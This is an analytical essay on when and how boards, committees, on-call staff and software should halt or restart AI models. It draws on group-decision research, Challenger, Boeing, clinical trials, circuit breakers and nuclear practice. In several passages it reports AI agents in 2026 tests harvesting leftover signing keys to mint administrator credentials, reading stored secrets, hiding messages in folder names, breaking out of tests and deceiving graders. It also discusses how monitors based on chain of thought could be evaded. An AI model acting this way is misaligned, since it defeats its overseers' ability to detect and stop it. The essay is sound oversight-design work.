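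This famous result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever part was doing better. The replication left out a step in which the original participants justified their first choice, which may matter if people escalate to defend their own reasoning. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page that tracks replications of his experiment, also lists a 2022 study with mixed results.

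Decision makers may also have a social reason to persist. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, in which people placed more trust in decision makers who escalated their commitment. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve releases and can also stop them, so they may have to reverse their own decision in public. The replications give only weak grounds for thinking that they would stick to a decision to justify themselves, but they might still worry that changing course would make them look unreliable.

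### What groups leave unsaid

Groups also tend to discuss what all their members already know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In some groups, every student received all the information. In others, each student received only part of it, selected to make the best candidate look worse, though the group had all of it between them.

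Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that 83 per cent of the fully informed groups chose the best candidate. Groups whose information was scattered among their members tended to choose whoever most members had preferred at the start. Discussion mostly reinforced their mistake, although it could have corrected it.

Stasser and Titus explain how this can happen with an example that fits a committee of three. Suppose there are seven equally good reasons to halt a model and four to continue. Every member knows all four reasons to continue and the same one reason to halt. Each also knows two more reasons to halt that nobody else knows, so each counts four reasons to continue and three to halt, although together they know all seven reasons to halt.

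Discussion may not reveal this. If each member mentions any given fact they know with probability p, a fact known to n members comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 30 per cent, a fact that all three know has a 66 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. On average the meeting will hear 2.6 reasons to continue and 2.5 to halt. A clear case for halting then looks like a near tie, even before allowing for people's tendency to mention facts that support the side they already favour.

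This finding has held up much better than escalation. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* and found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than fully informed ones. Money didn't solve the problem in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008), where participants were paid for choosing the best candidate but their groups still did worse than random guessing would have. Deadlines probably make the bias worse. According to the University of Kansas' *Shared Information Bias*, it grows when time limits make members eager to finish and weakens when they care most about deciding well.

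OpenAI's warnings were scattered in this way before the Hugging Face break-in, and the leaders who restarted the tests in July had not heard about the message board. Before the discussion starts, a chair can ask each person what they know that the others may not.

Groupthink is the best-known explanation for bad group decisions, but the evidence for it is weaker. The psychologist Irving Janis proposed it in 1972 after studying foreign-policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so much that they stop raising doubts.

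In *Groupthink*, Callaway and Esser (1984) tested Janis's theory by varying groups' cohesiveness and the quality of their decision procedures. Moderately cohesive groups decided best, and highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to do worst, as Janis would expect. But the researchers found this pattern only after redefining which groups counted as cohesive, and they called the support for the theory mixed. Staw and colleagues note that every case behind Janis's theory involved an outside threat, so the threat may have caused the poor decisions instead of the cohesiveness.

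Laboratory studies have more consistently linked poor decisions to time pressure and to leaders who shut down discussion. Experimenters have also improved decisions under groupthink conditions by giving groups an excuse in advance for doing badly. That suggests the company can take an easy precaution by telling members of an oversight body beforehand that it won't punish an honest false alarm.

### The night before the Challenger launch

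The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA by teleconference that cold weather could stiffen the seals. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

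NASA's managers objected. One said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer for about half an hour. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections.

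Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that engineers normally had to prove a flight was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses, and the engineers couldn't prove theirs because nobody had flown the seals at such low temperatures.

Poor pooling of information describes this failure better than groupthink does, since the engineers argued openly and at length. Thiokol's charts left out the flights with undamaged seals, which made the link with temperature hard to see. The commission later compared all 24 flights. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about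 one in 300. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the teleconference.

A written rule against launching below a minimum seal temperature, unless someone could show it was safe, would have returned the burden of proof to those who wanted to launch. A requirement to pass serious objections to the final decision-maker might also have stopped the launch. But hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), shows that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept seal damage over several years as shuttles kept returning safely. If NASA had postponed the launch and flown safely on a warmer day, many people there would probably have remembered the engineers' warning as a false alarm.

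### Boeing's board between two crashes

Boeing's directors had much more time. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed 132 days later, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The most detailed account of the board comes from a September 2021 ruling by Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Shareholders had sued the directors, who asked her to dismiss the case. At that stage a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiffs' well-supported allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what happened.

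The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors did not discuss safety regularly, and that employees had no formal way to bring safety concerns to the board. They also alleged that the board first met about the Lion Air crash nearly four weeks later, on 23 November, in an optional call. According to the complaint, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and did not seriously consider grounding it until after the second crash.

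Zurn let the main claim against the directors proceed. They settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial.

If the allegations are true, the main failure of Boeing's board was relying on management for nearly all its information. Threat rigidity may have contributed, since Boeing publicly drew attention to the airline's maintenance and the pilots' actions after the first crash, and a board that blames outsiders is more likely to support its executives. Escalation of commitment may also have played a part because Boeing had invested heavily in the MAX, but no public evidence shows that this was why the directors held back.

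Before the first crash, Boeing's board could have set up a safety committee that heard directly from engineers. It could also have agreed to meet within a day or two of any fatal crash of a new model, and to require management to explain at that meeting why the aircraft should keep flying. The board created a permanent safety committee in August 2019, after both crashes.

Even a well-prepared board might have left the MAX in service after the first crash. A single accident can have many causes, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose to warn pilots instead of grounding the aircraft. An FAA analysis from December 2018, which became public a year later, estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on the software. It is unclear whether Boeing's directors saw that estimate before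 the second crash.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision moments before the public. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, many for jobs Microsoft had offered. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

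OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but had moved quickly and had not investigated fully, told important partners in advance or given Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

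The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they lacked information about how employees and Microsoft would react. People outside the board held most of that information, so sharing their own knowledge more carefully would not have been enough. The directors could have used a premortem, an exercise that Klein devised and Kahneman also recommends. Members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously, take two minutes to write down why, and then read out their reasons in turn. One of the four directors could easily have written that the staff would leave with Altman. They could then have prepared a fuller public explanation, lined up a successor who had the staff's support, or decided to wait.

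Consulting anyone else would have risked exposing the plan. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said they feared Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. But the four could have held a premortem in private. Even so, better preparation might not have kept Altman out, since employees were loyal to him and were about to sell shares at a company valuation of roughly $86 billion. OpenAI has not published WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders can't judge how strong the board's case was.

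The four directors were dismissing a person, but a board that halts a model would also depend on staff and partners to carry out its decision. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, voted for the dismissal and signed the employees' letter against it three days later. In a 2025 deposition, he testified that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

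## Do triggers and default rules agreed in advance improve the decision?

An oversight body can avoid some of the mistakes that groups make under pressure by agreeing on triggers and default rules while it still has time to think. Few such rules existed for AI in 2025. In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human oversight should set off an emergency response. OpenAI has since adopted such a threshold, but it is too new to have much of a track record, so most of the evidence comes from medicine and stock markets.

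### When is a halt worth its cost?

If a halt would prevent all of the harm, it is worthwhile when p, the probability that the danger is real, is greater than C/L, where C is the cost of halting and L is the harm. But a halt often comes too late to prevent some of the harm. If it prevents only a share e, it avoids peL of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when p is greater than C/(eL).

In an invented case, halting costs $20 million and the harm would be $2 billion. If a halt would prevent all of the harm, e is 1 and the company should halt once the danger is more than 1 per cent likely. If it would prevent only half, the threshold rises to 2 per cent. If it would prevent only one hundredth of the harm, the halt would save no more than it costs, even if the danger were certain.

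People easily forget about e, which can fall quickly. A company that withdraws its model after a thief has copied the weights does nothing about the thief's copy. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes a case from 19 July, the day OpenAI began stopping its tests. In a separate test run, another model found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to create a new administrator credential. Stopping only the run that raised the alarm would have left those keys for other models to use.

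Nobody will know p, L or e exactly, but rough figures are often enough. In the example with a 1 per cent threshold, directors who think the danger is between 5 and 30 per cent likely don't need to agree on a figure, because the whole range is above the threshold.

Timing is harder, because waiting brings information but also lets the harm grow. Suppose that a test will show for certain, in one hour, whether the danger is real. Call d the share of the harm that becomes unpreventable during that hour. A company that halts at once pays C. A company that waits pays for a halt only if the danger is real, but then it also suffers the harm done in the meantime, so its expected loss is p(C + dL). Waiting is better only while d is below C(1 − p)/(pL). With the same $20 million and $2 billion, and a halt that would prevent everything if it came immediately, the limits are:

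| Chance that the danger is real | Share of the harm that can slip away before waiting becomes the worse choice |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% |

The assumptions behind these limits favour waiting. Few real tests give a certain answer in an hour, and the calculation counts the full $20 million cost of a halt even if the company could lift it an hour later. Suppose instead that an hour's halt over a false alarm costs $1 million, and that an hour's delay would make 10 per cent of the harm unpreventable. Halting while staff investigate is then better if the danger is more than about 0.5 per cent likely. Most training runs and internal tests probably fit this description, but a consumer product may not if customers start leaving in the first hour and don't come back.

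During an incident, staff can easily justify waiting another half hour, and then another, because each delay looks short and might bring the answer. A default rule, agreed before anyone knows which incident it will apply to, limits the total wait. It also determines what happens if the person who should decide is asleep.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a rule of this kind for its research systems. Automated monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

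OpenAI separately aims to send the alert itself within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes two periods. An agent could therefore have an hour between the first detection and the pause, even if everyone follows the rule.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what the Challenger engineers faced. This makes sense because an alert is more likely to be real if responders have seriously tried and failed to disprove it. Suppose that one in ten top-level alerts is real, and that in half an hour responders can clear 80 per cent of the false ones without clearing a real one. Out of 100 alerts, they would clear 72 and pause for 28, of which 10 would be real. An alert that they could not clear would have a 36 per cent chance of being real, up from 10 per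 cent before the check. The other 18 pauses would be unnecessary. If each wasted $100,000 of computing time, the total would be $1.8 million, which is cheap if even one of the ten real alerts would have led to a break-in at another company.

On 19 July the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 UTC, about five hours before OpenAI began stopping its tests. Some damage would still have occurred. Agents would have read about 85 of OpenAI's stored secrets in the first half hour at that afternoon's average rate, although they may well have read them in bursts rather than at a steady rate.

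It is less clear that the published rule would have applied to the alert of 27 June. Responders could hardly have shown that the alert was false, because, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had found agents using the message-board service as a "network pivot", a stepping stone to other machines. But the alert came from a conventional security tool that had noticed a port sweep, in which a program tries many points on a network to find a way in. The rule covers only the highest-level alerts from the new monitors. Somebody would also have had to grade the June alert as severe, and the staff on call that day evidently didn't think it was.

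The published rule also covers only what people should do when they are paged, not what happens if none of them answers. A full default rule would have the system pause itself at the deadline. In late August, OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term measure and fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the eventual goal.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards that. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, says that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet from training, and that research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Rules about when to stop depend on a working shutdown mechanism, and 35 seconds is a great improvement on September,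 when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed and a model kept running for two and a half hours.

OpenAI has also proposed a default that would apply before anything goes wrong. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Under such a rule, a run would stop unless the developer produced the documents. OpenAI was still writing the framework to put this into practice, and it described full safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) as an aspiration.

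### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medicine has decades of experience with rules for stopping trials of drugs that might turn out to work. In a large trial, a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians, independent of the company or agency running the trial, periodically reviews the results. If the drug is clearly killing people or saving them, the committee recommends stopping the trial.

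Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. Researchers usually accept a result as real if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5 per cent of the time. If a committee applies that standard at each of five looks, a useless drug has about a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once. A stopping boundary sets a stricter standard for each look to keep the overall risk at 5 per cent. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one of the most widely used boundaries in 1979. With five evenly spaced looks, its threshold is about five in a million at the first look and loosens to about 4 per cent by the last.

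AI monitors have the same problem on a much larger scale. If a monitor checked each of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July tests once, and wrongly flagged one harmless agent in a thousand, it would have a 70 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. An alert threshold that seems strict for one agent can therefore produce far too many false alarms when applied to a large group.

A boundary is most useful when the results contradict what everyone expects. In the 1980s doctors commonly gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, on the reasonable theory that irregular heartbeats lead to sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was meant to confirm the benefit, but its monitoring committee also had an advisory boundary for harm. In April 1989 investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because patients taking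 them were dying more often. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Without a boundary for harm, a committee that believed in the drugs might have taken longer to accept the evidence against them.

Committees treat stopping boundaries as advisory, and sometimes they are right to continue a trial after its results cross one. In the CHARM trials of candesartan, a heart failure drug, the early results on deaths crossed the boundary for benefit. The committee let the trials continue, partly because the effect looked too large to be true. By the end, the reduction in deaths had shrunk to 9 per cent and was of borderline statistical significance. A committee may also reasonably continue if important data are missing or if the results on another outcome support the opposite conclusion. It can also stop a trial before any boundary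 is crossed if an unexpected side effect appears.

The way the effect shrank in CHARM is typical. In the medical journal JAMA, Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. The relative risks in the trials that stopped early were, on average, 71 per cent of those in the others, so the treatments looked considerably better than they probably were. Results tend to cross a boundary when chance pushes them towards it. After a halt, an AI company should likewise expect the evidence that tripped the trigger to often look weaker a week later. Directors shouldn't take this alone as proof that halting was a mistake.

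The numbers in these boundaries do not transfer to AI. Statisticians can calculate them because a trial assigns patients at random, counts the same outcome in both groups and has a known number of interim reviews. An AI incident has no control group, and the worst outcomes have never occurred. The trial committee also has days to discuss a result, while an engineer woken at night by an AI incident has half an hour.

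Clinical trials' use of separate written standards for different conclusions transfers better to AI. Trial designers often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. An AI company could similarly let staff halt a model before a trigger is reached, and require written reasons from anyone who wants to keep it running once the trigger has been reached.

### Crisis checklists in the operating room

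Once a group has decided to act, it still has to remember what to do. Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tested whether checklists helped operating-room teams with emergencies such as cardiac arrest and severe allergic reactions. Seventeen teams from three hospitals worked through 106 simulated crises, about half with checklists and half from memory. The teams missed 23 per cent of the life-saving steps from memory and 6 per cent with the checklists, and every team did better with them. Of the participants, 97 per cent said that if one of these crises occurred during their own operation, they would want the team to use the checklist.

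This is good evidence for part of what an AI company needs. Surgical teams are skilled but rarely see any one of these crises, and a written prompt stopped them from forgetting steps they already knew. A company switching off a model has a similar list of steps, which might include preserving logs, revoking credentials and warning customers who run safety-critical services. But the checklists covered how to treat crises that doctors already understood. They didn't help anyone decide whether a strange reading was a crisis, which was the problem at OpenAI on 27 June.

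The simulation couldn't show whether patients would live longer either. There is reason for caution in the results for a different tool, the routine checklist that surgical teams run through before and after ordinary operations. An international study of eight hospitals in 2009 found that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after they introduced the checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had pushed hospitals to adopt such checklists, and found that the death rate had gone from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Hospitals may have reported using the checklist without changing much about how their teams worked. A playbook that a company writes to satisfy a regulator could easily have just as little effect on what the company does.

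### Stock-market circuit breakers

Circuit breakers come closest to a pure default rule, because they halt trading without anyone having to decide. The United States introduced them for the whole stock market after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and investment firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

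China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market until the next day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell far enough to trigger both. On 7 January it triggered the 15-minute break again, then fell the remaining two points within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. The market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that evening.

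China's regulators blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell while they still can, pushing prices towards the threshold. That is plausible, but investors had other reasons to sell, including weak economic news and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The American working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. The design of China's rule probably made the selling worse. The first threshold was a move of 5 per cent, which had been common in Shanghai and Shenzhen during the turmoil of 2015, and the second was so close that the first halt served mainly as a warning to sell.

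An AI company that sets two levels of trigger should therefore leave enough room between them for people to act usefully at the first. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company Concordia AI that uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits on acceptable risk. A model near a yellow line gets more protection and oversight, while crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or release. However, the early warning would be only about as useful as Shanghai's 15 minutes if a model could go from yellow to red in a single training run.

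A halt also has to last long enough for people to learn something. When Chinese traders returned after a 15-minute halt, they had learned little except that a second halt was near. OpenAI's restart on 7 July had a similar weakness, because staff had repaired the service without finding out why the company's models kept attacking it.

Customers and staff might also rush to act before an AI trigger is reached. Businesses that expect to lose a model could send it as much work as possible in the last hours, and researchers who expect a pause could hurry to finish a run. A company can reduce the customer rush by limiting usage before it announces a withdrawal.

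In other ways, exchanges have an easier task. They can measure an index every second, and nobody disputes its value. A halt also stops every trader at once, so none loses ground to a competitor. Very few AI triggers are as clear as a share index. One is internet contact by a training system that should have none, which is presumably why OpenAI made that stop automatic first.

### What if the danger isn't on the list?

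Triggers drawn up in April 2026 would probably not have included agents hiding messages in folder names, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, which the company's capability thresholds did not cover. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was working on new benchmarks to account for the latest cyber capabilities.

Triggers can cover more if they describe effects instead of methods. For example, "An agent has obtained a credential that nobody gave it" would have caught several of the steps towards the Hugging Face break-in, whichever flaw the agents used. The list will still always be incomplete, and the more serious risk is that people conclude that an unlisted event can't justify a halt. A company can guard against this by stating in the rule that staff may stop work for any good reason, listed or not. Medical monitoring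 committees already work this way when they stop a trial over an unforeseen side effect.

### Can people get round a trigger?

Staff who don't want to pause a model can avoid it without openly breaking a rule. They can grade an alert as moderate when only severe ones lead to a pause, choose a test that the model is unlikely to fail, or declare an alert false just before the deadline. English hospitals had to deal with most emergency patients within four hours, and Locker and Mason (2005), in the *BMJ*, found a sharp peak in patients leaving the department during the last 20 minutes before that limit. Some of that peak was surely due to staff working faster, which was the purpose of the target. But if OpenAI staff declare a large share of alerts false in the 29th minute, someone should review them.

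Models could also game triggers. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Fortune reports that research, some of it from Anthropic, has shown that this text does not always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought. The July evidence was fairly reassuring. According to OpenAI, agents that tried to deceive the automated graders were highly explicit about it in their reasoning. Models may not remain this explicit, particularly if developers train them to avoid whatever the monitors flag.

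### False alarms and tired responders

A rule that produces too many pauses will wear out the people who apply it. Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days in five adult intensive care units with 77 beds. Audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms they checked, 89 per cent were false. Nurses in such a unit have to ignore some alarms to get any work done. Anthropic had a smaller version of this problem in the spring, when reviewers dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments.

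Companies can have fewer forced pauses by reserving them for the most serious alerts. *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports results from the company's earlier monitoring of its internal coding agents. As of March 2026, about 1,000 conversations had raised moderate alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate attempts to provoke the system, and none had reached the highest level. On those figures, a rule that forced a pause only at the highest level would not have interrupted anyone.

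But a threshold that is never reached is also hard to trust, because nobody can tell whether the models behaved well or the threshold was too high. Staff also get no practice. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of automated checks before a human responds, and says that the company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Such tests are the right way to find out whether the threshold is too high, because testers know in advance which alerts should reach a person. A board would find it useful to know how many of these planted incidents reached a responder and how long the pause then took.

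### What stops a company rewriting the rule?

A company that writes its own triggers can change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause shows that a board can't assume its company's triggers will stay in place. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is even easier to change, because a blog post describes it as the "current implementation" and nothing obliges the company to tell anyone if it changes the limit to 60 minutes.

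At least once, though, a threshold did hold. When OpenAI got the results of its Astra tests in August, it said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company therefore paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The existing framework had some effect because OpenAI acted on doubt when it could have waited for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said it would revise the framework, so the next model may not face the same requirement.

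Banning changes to triggers would be a mistake, because some triggers are bad. Chinese regulators were right to drop a circuit breaker that was closing the market every few days. Clinical trials offer a better safeguard. Researchers may amend a trial's plan while it is running, but they should do so without having seen the results, so that the results can't influence the change. An AI company could do the same by applying any weaker trigger only to models it has not yet begun testing. It could still relax a trigger for a model that has already set it off, but it should have to call that an exception and explain it.

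### Will the monitors still work?

Triggers depend on somebody noticing the event. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the usual way to monitor agents is to have one advanced model review another's actions and written reasoning. On 2 December, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this kind of review possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

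OpenAI's own research supports this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some design changes improved the first ability, while RL and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

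This is the most serious objection, because a rule cannot respond to something nobody sees, however well it is drafted. But triggers based on what a model does to the machines around it should remain effective for longer than triggers based on what it appears to be thinking. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from conventional security monitoring, which detected a port sweep and unusual requests involving credentials. No one had to read a model's reasoning to detect either. A skilled model may also learn to make its actions look ordinary, however.

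A company can also make the loss of visibility a trigger. If a monitor stops reporting, as OpenAI's might have done once agents had its credentials on 19 July, or if its logs no longer match what the machines did, the people on call can't show that nothing is wrong. Under the logic of the 30-minute rule, they should then pause the work even if no alert has arrived. A gradual decline in visibility could also be a trigger. If a new model evades the monitor in planted tests much more often than the last one did, the default could be to deny it access to tools until the monitor has improved enough to detect those evasions.

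## Who should be allowed to stop a model, and who to restart it?

Even a well-designed trigger needs someone with the authority to stop the model, and someone must later decide whether it can run again. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that organisations give up control of AI one delegation at a time, until nobody can refuse. McKee counts people as being in control only if they would notice a serious failure, could contest the decision, could halt the system and undo what it has done, and would face consequences for failing to act. That last condition is easy to overlook. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious test didn't need to stop, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they risked any personal consequences for this advice.

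### Four ways to assign the power to stop

| Who can stop the model | Speed | Likely errors | Accountability | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full board | Hours or days | Missed alarms, because directors wait for management's account | Minutes record the vote, but many people share the blame | High: directors answer to investors and work closely with the chief executive |
| A small standing committee | Perhaps an hour, if members answer | Also missed alarms, though members can build up experience | Good: a few named people | Moderate: fewer commercial duties, but the same dependence on management |
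| On-call staff, with board review afterwards | Minutes | Dismissing real alerts that look routine; stopping harmless work | Good if one named person decides, poor if several teams do | Little from investors, a lot from managers and colleagues |
| Software | Seconds | False alarms, and silence about anything its designers didn't foresee | Rests with whoever set the threshold | None during the incident, but plenty when people set the threshold |

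A small committee can be harder to assemble than a full board. If each director has a 70 per cent chance of answering the phone within half an hour, a board of seven that needs four members has an 87 per cent chance of meeting, but a committee of two that needs both has only a 49 per cent chance. If any one member of a committee of three can order a halt, the chance of reaching someone with authority rises to 97 per cent. These figures assume that directors' availability is independent, which is too optimistic in the middle of the night, but the voting rule can still matter more than the number of members.

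On-call staff see the evidence directly, but they also have to face the colleagues whose work they interrupt. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes e-mails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the company's models went rogue. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. An engineer given that answer will probably hesitate to stop a run over an ambiguous alert.

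OpenAI has since dismissed three safety and alignment employees, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the way it handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if staff are afraid, they will be slower to stop a model, whatever the reasons for the dismissals. American nuclear regulations forbid plant owners from punishing employees who raise safety concerns, and an AI company that relies on staff on call to stop a model needs an equivalent rule.

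The board's review could also unintentionally discourage halts. If directors examine only the halts, staff will learn that they can avoid awkward questions by letting a run continue. Directors could avoid this by also reviewing a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed.

It should also be clear whose job it is to stop the work. OpenAI's 30-minute rule leaves the pause to "those teams", meaning safety, security and research. Each team could easily wait for another to act, and the research team has the most to lose from a pause. McKee would make a named person responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out.

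Software can stop a model without hesitating, and OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. This makes sense when agents can read hundreds of passwords in an afternoon. But someone must decide in advance what counts as severe, and commercial pressure can influence that choice months before any incident. A capable model might also disable the shutdown system, and in September OpenAI's automatic stop failed without any reported sabotage. An automatic stop should therefore supplement the on-call engineer's authority. If the company treats it as a replacement, people may assume that a run is safe because the software hasn't stopped it.

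### Should stopping be easier than restarting?

Many safety arrangements let one person stop a process but require several people to approve its return. The argument for doing this with AI models rests on five premises:

1. Whoever decides in the first few minutes knows less than they will know later.
2. The company can undo a mistaken halt, but often can't undo the harm from a mistaken decision to continue.
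3. A short halt costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.
4. Staff are under more pressure to keep a model running than to stop it, so a rule that treats the two choices alike will produce too few halts.
5. Whatever caused the problem will still be there at restart unless somebody has found and removed it.

If all five are true, one person's reasonable suspicion should be enough to stop a model, and whoever wants to restart it should have to show that the cause is gone.

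The first premise is almost always true, but by itself it only supports waiting in whichever state is safer. The second and third premises are needed to show that this is the halted state. The e-mails that OpenAI's executives dismissed support the fourth. A junior engineer may feel the opposite pressure, fearing blame for a disaster more than the consequences of a pause, but the public record of 2026 contains more examples of staff who let work continue. OpenAI's restart on 7 July, after repairs that left the models unchanged, illustrates the fifth.

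Making restarts very hard, however, makes people reluctant to stop a model. Suppose that a halt costs $1 million an hour and would prevent $2 billion of harm. If staff can lift the halt after an hour, halting is worthwhile when the harm is more than 0.05 per cent likely. If every halt leads to a two-week review, the cost is $336 million and the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. That defeats the purpose of giving the engineer on call a stop button, because they would be right to think much harder before pressing it.

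The review should therefore depend on what staff find. If they can show within the hour that the alert was false, the person on call could restart the run and record the reason. The slow procedure should apply when the alert was real or nobody can explain it.

### How nuclear plants stop and restart

American nuclear plants have used a graded system like this for decades. If a measurement such as pressure or water level passes a set limit, the protection system inserts control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. The industry's 1976 standard for running plants, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed, also gives the operator at the controls the authority and responsibility to shut the reactor down. The operator must do so if they judge that the reactor's safety is in jeopardy, or if the automatic system should have acted and did not.

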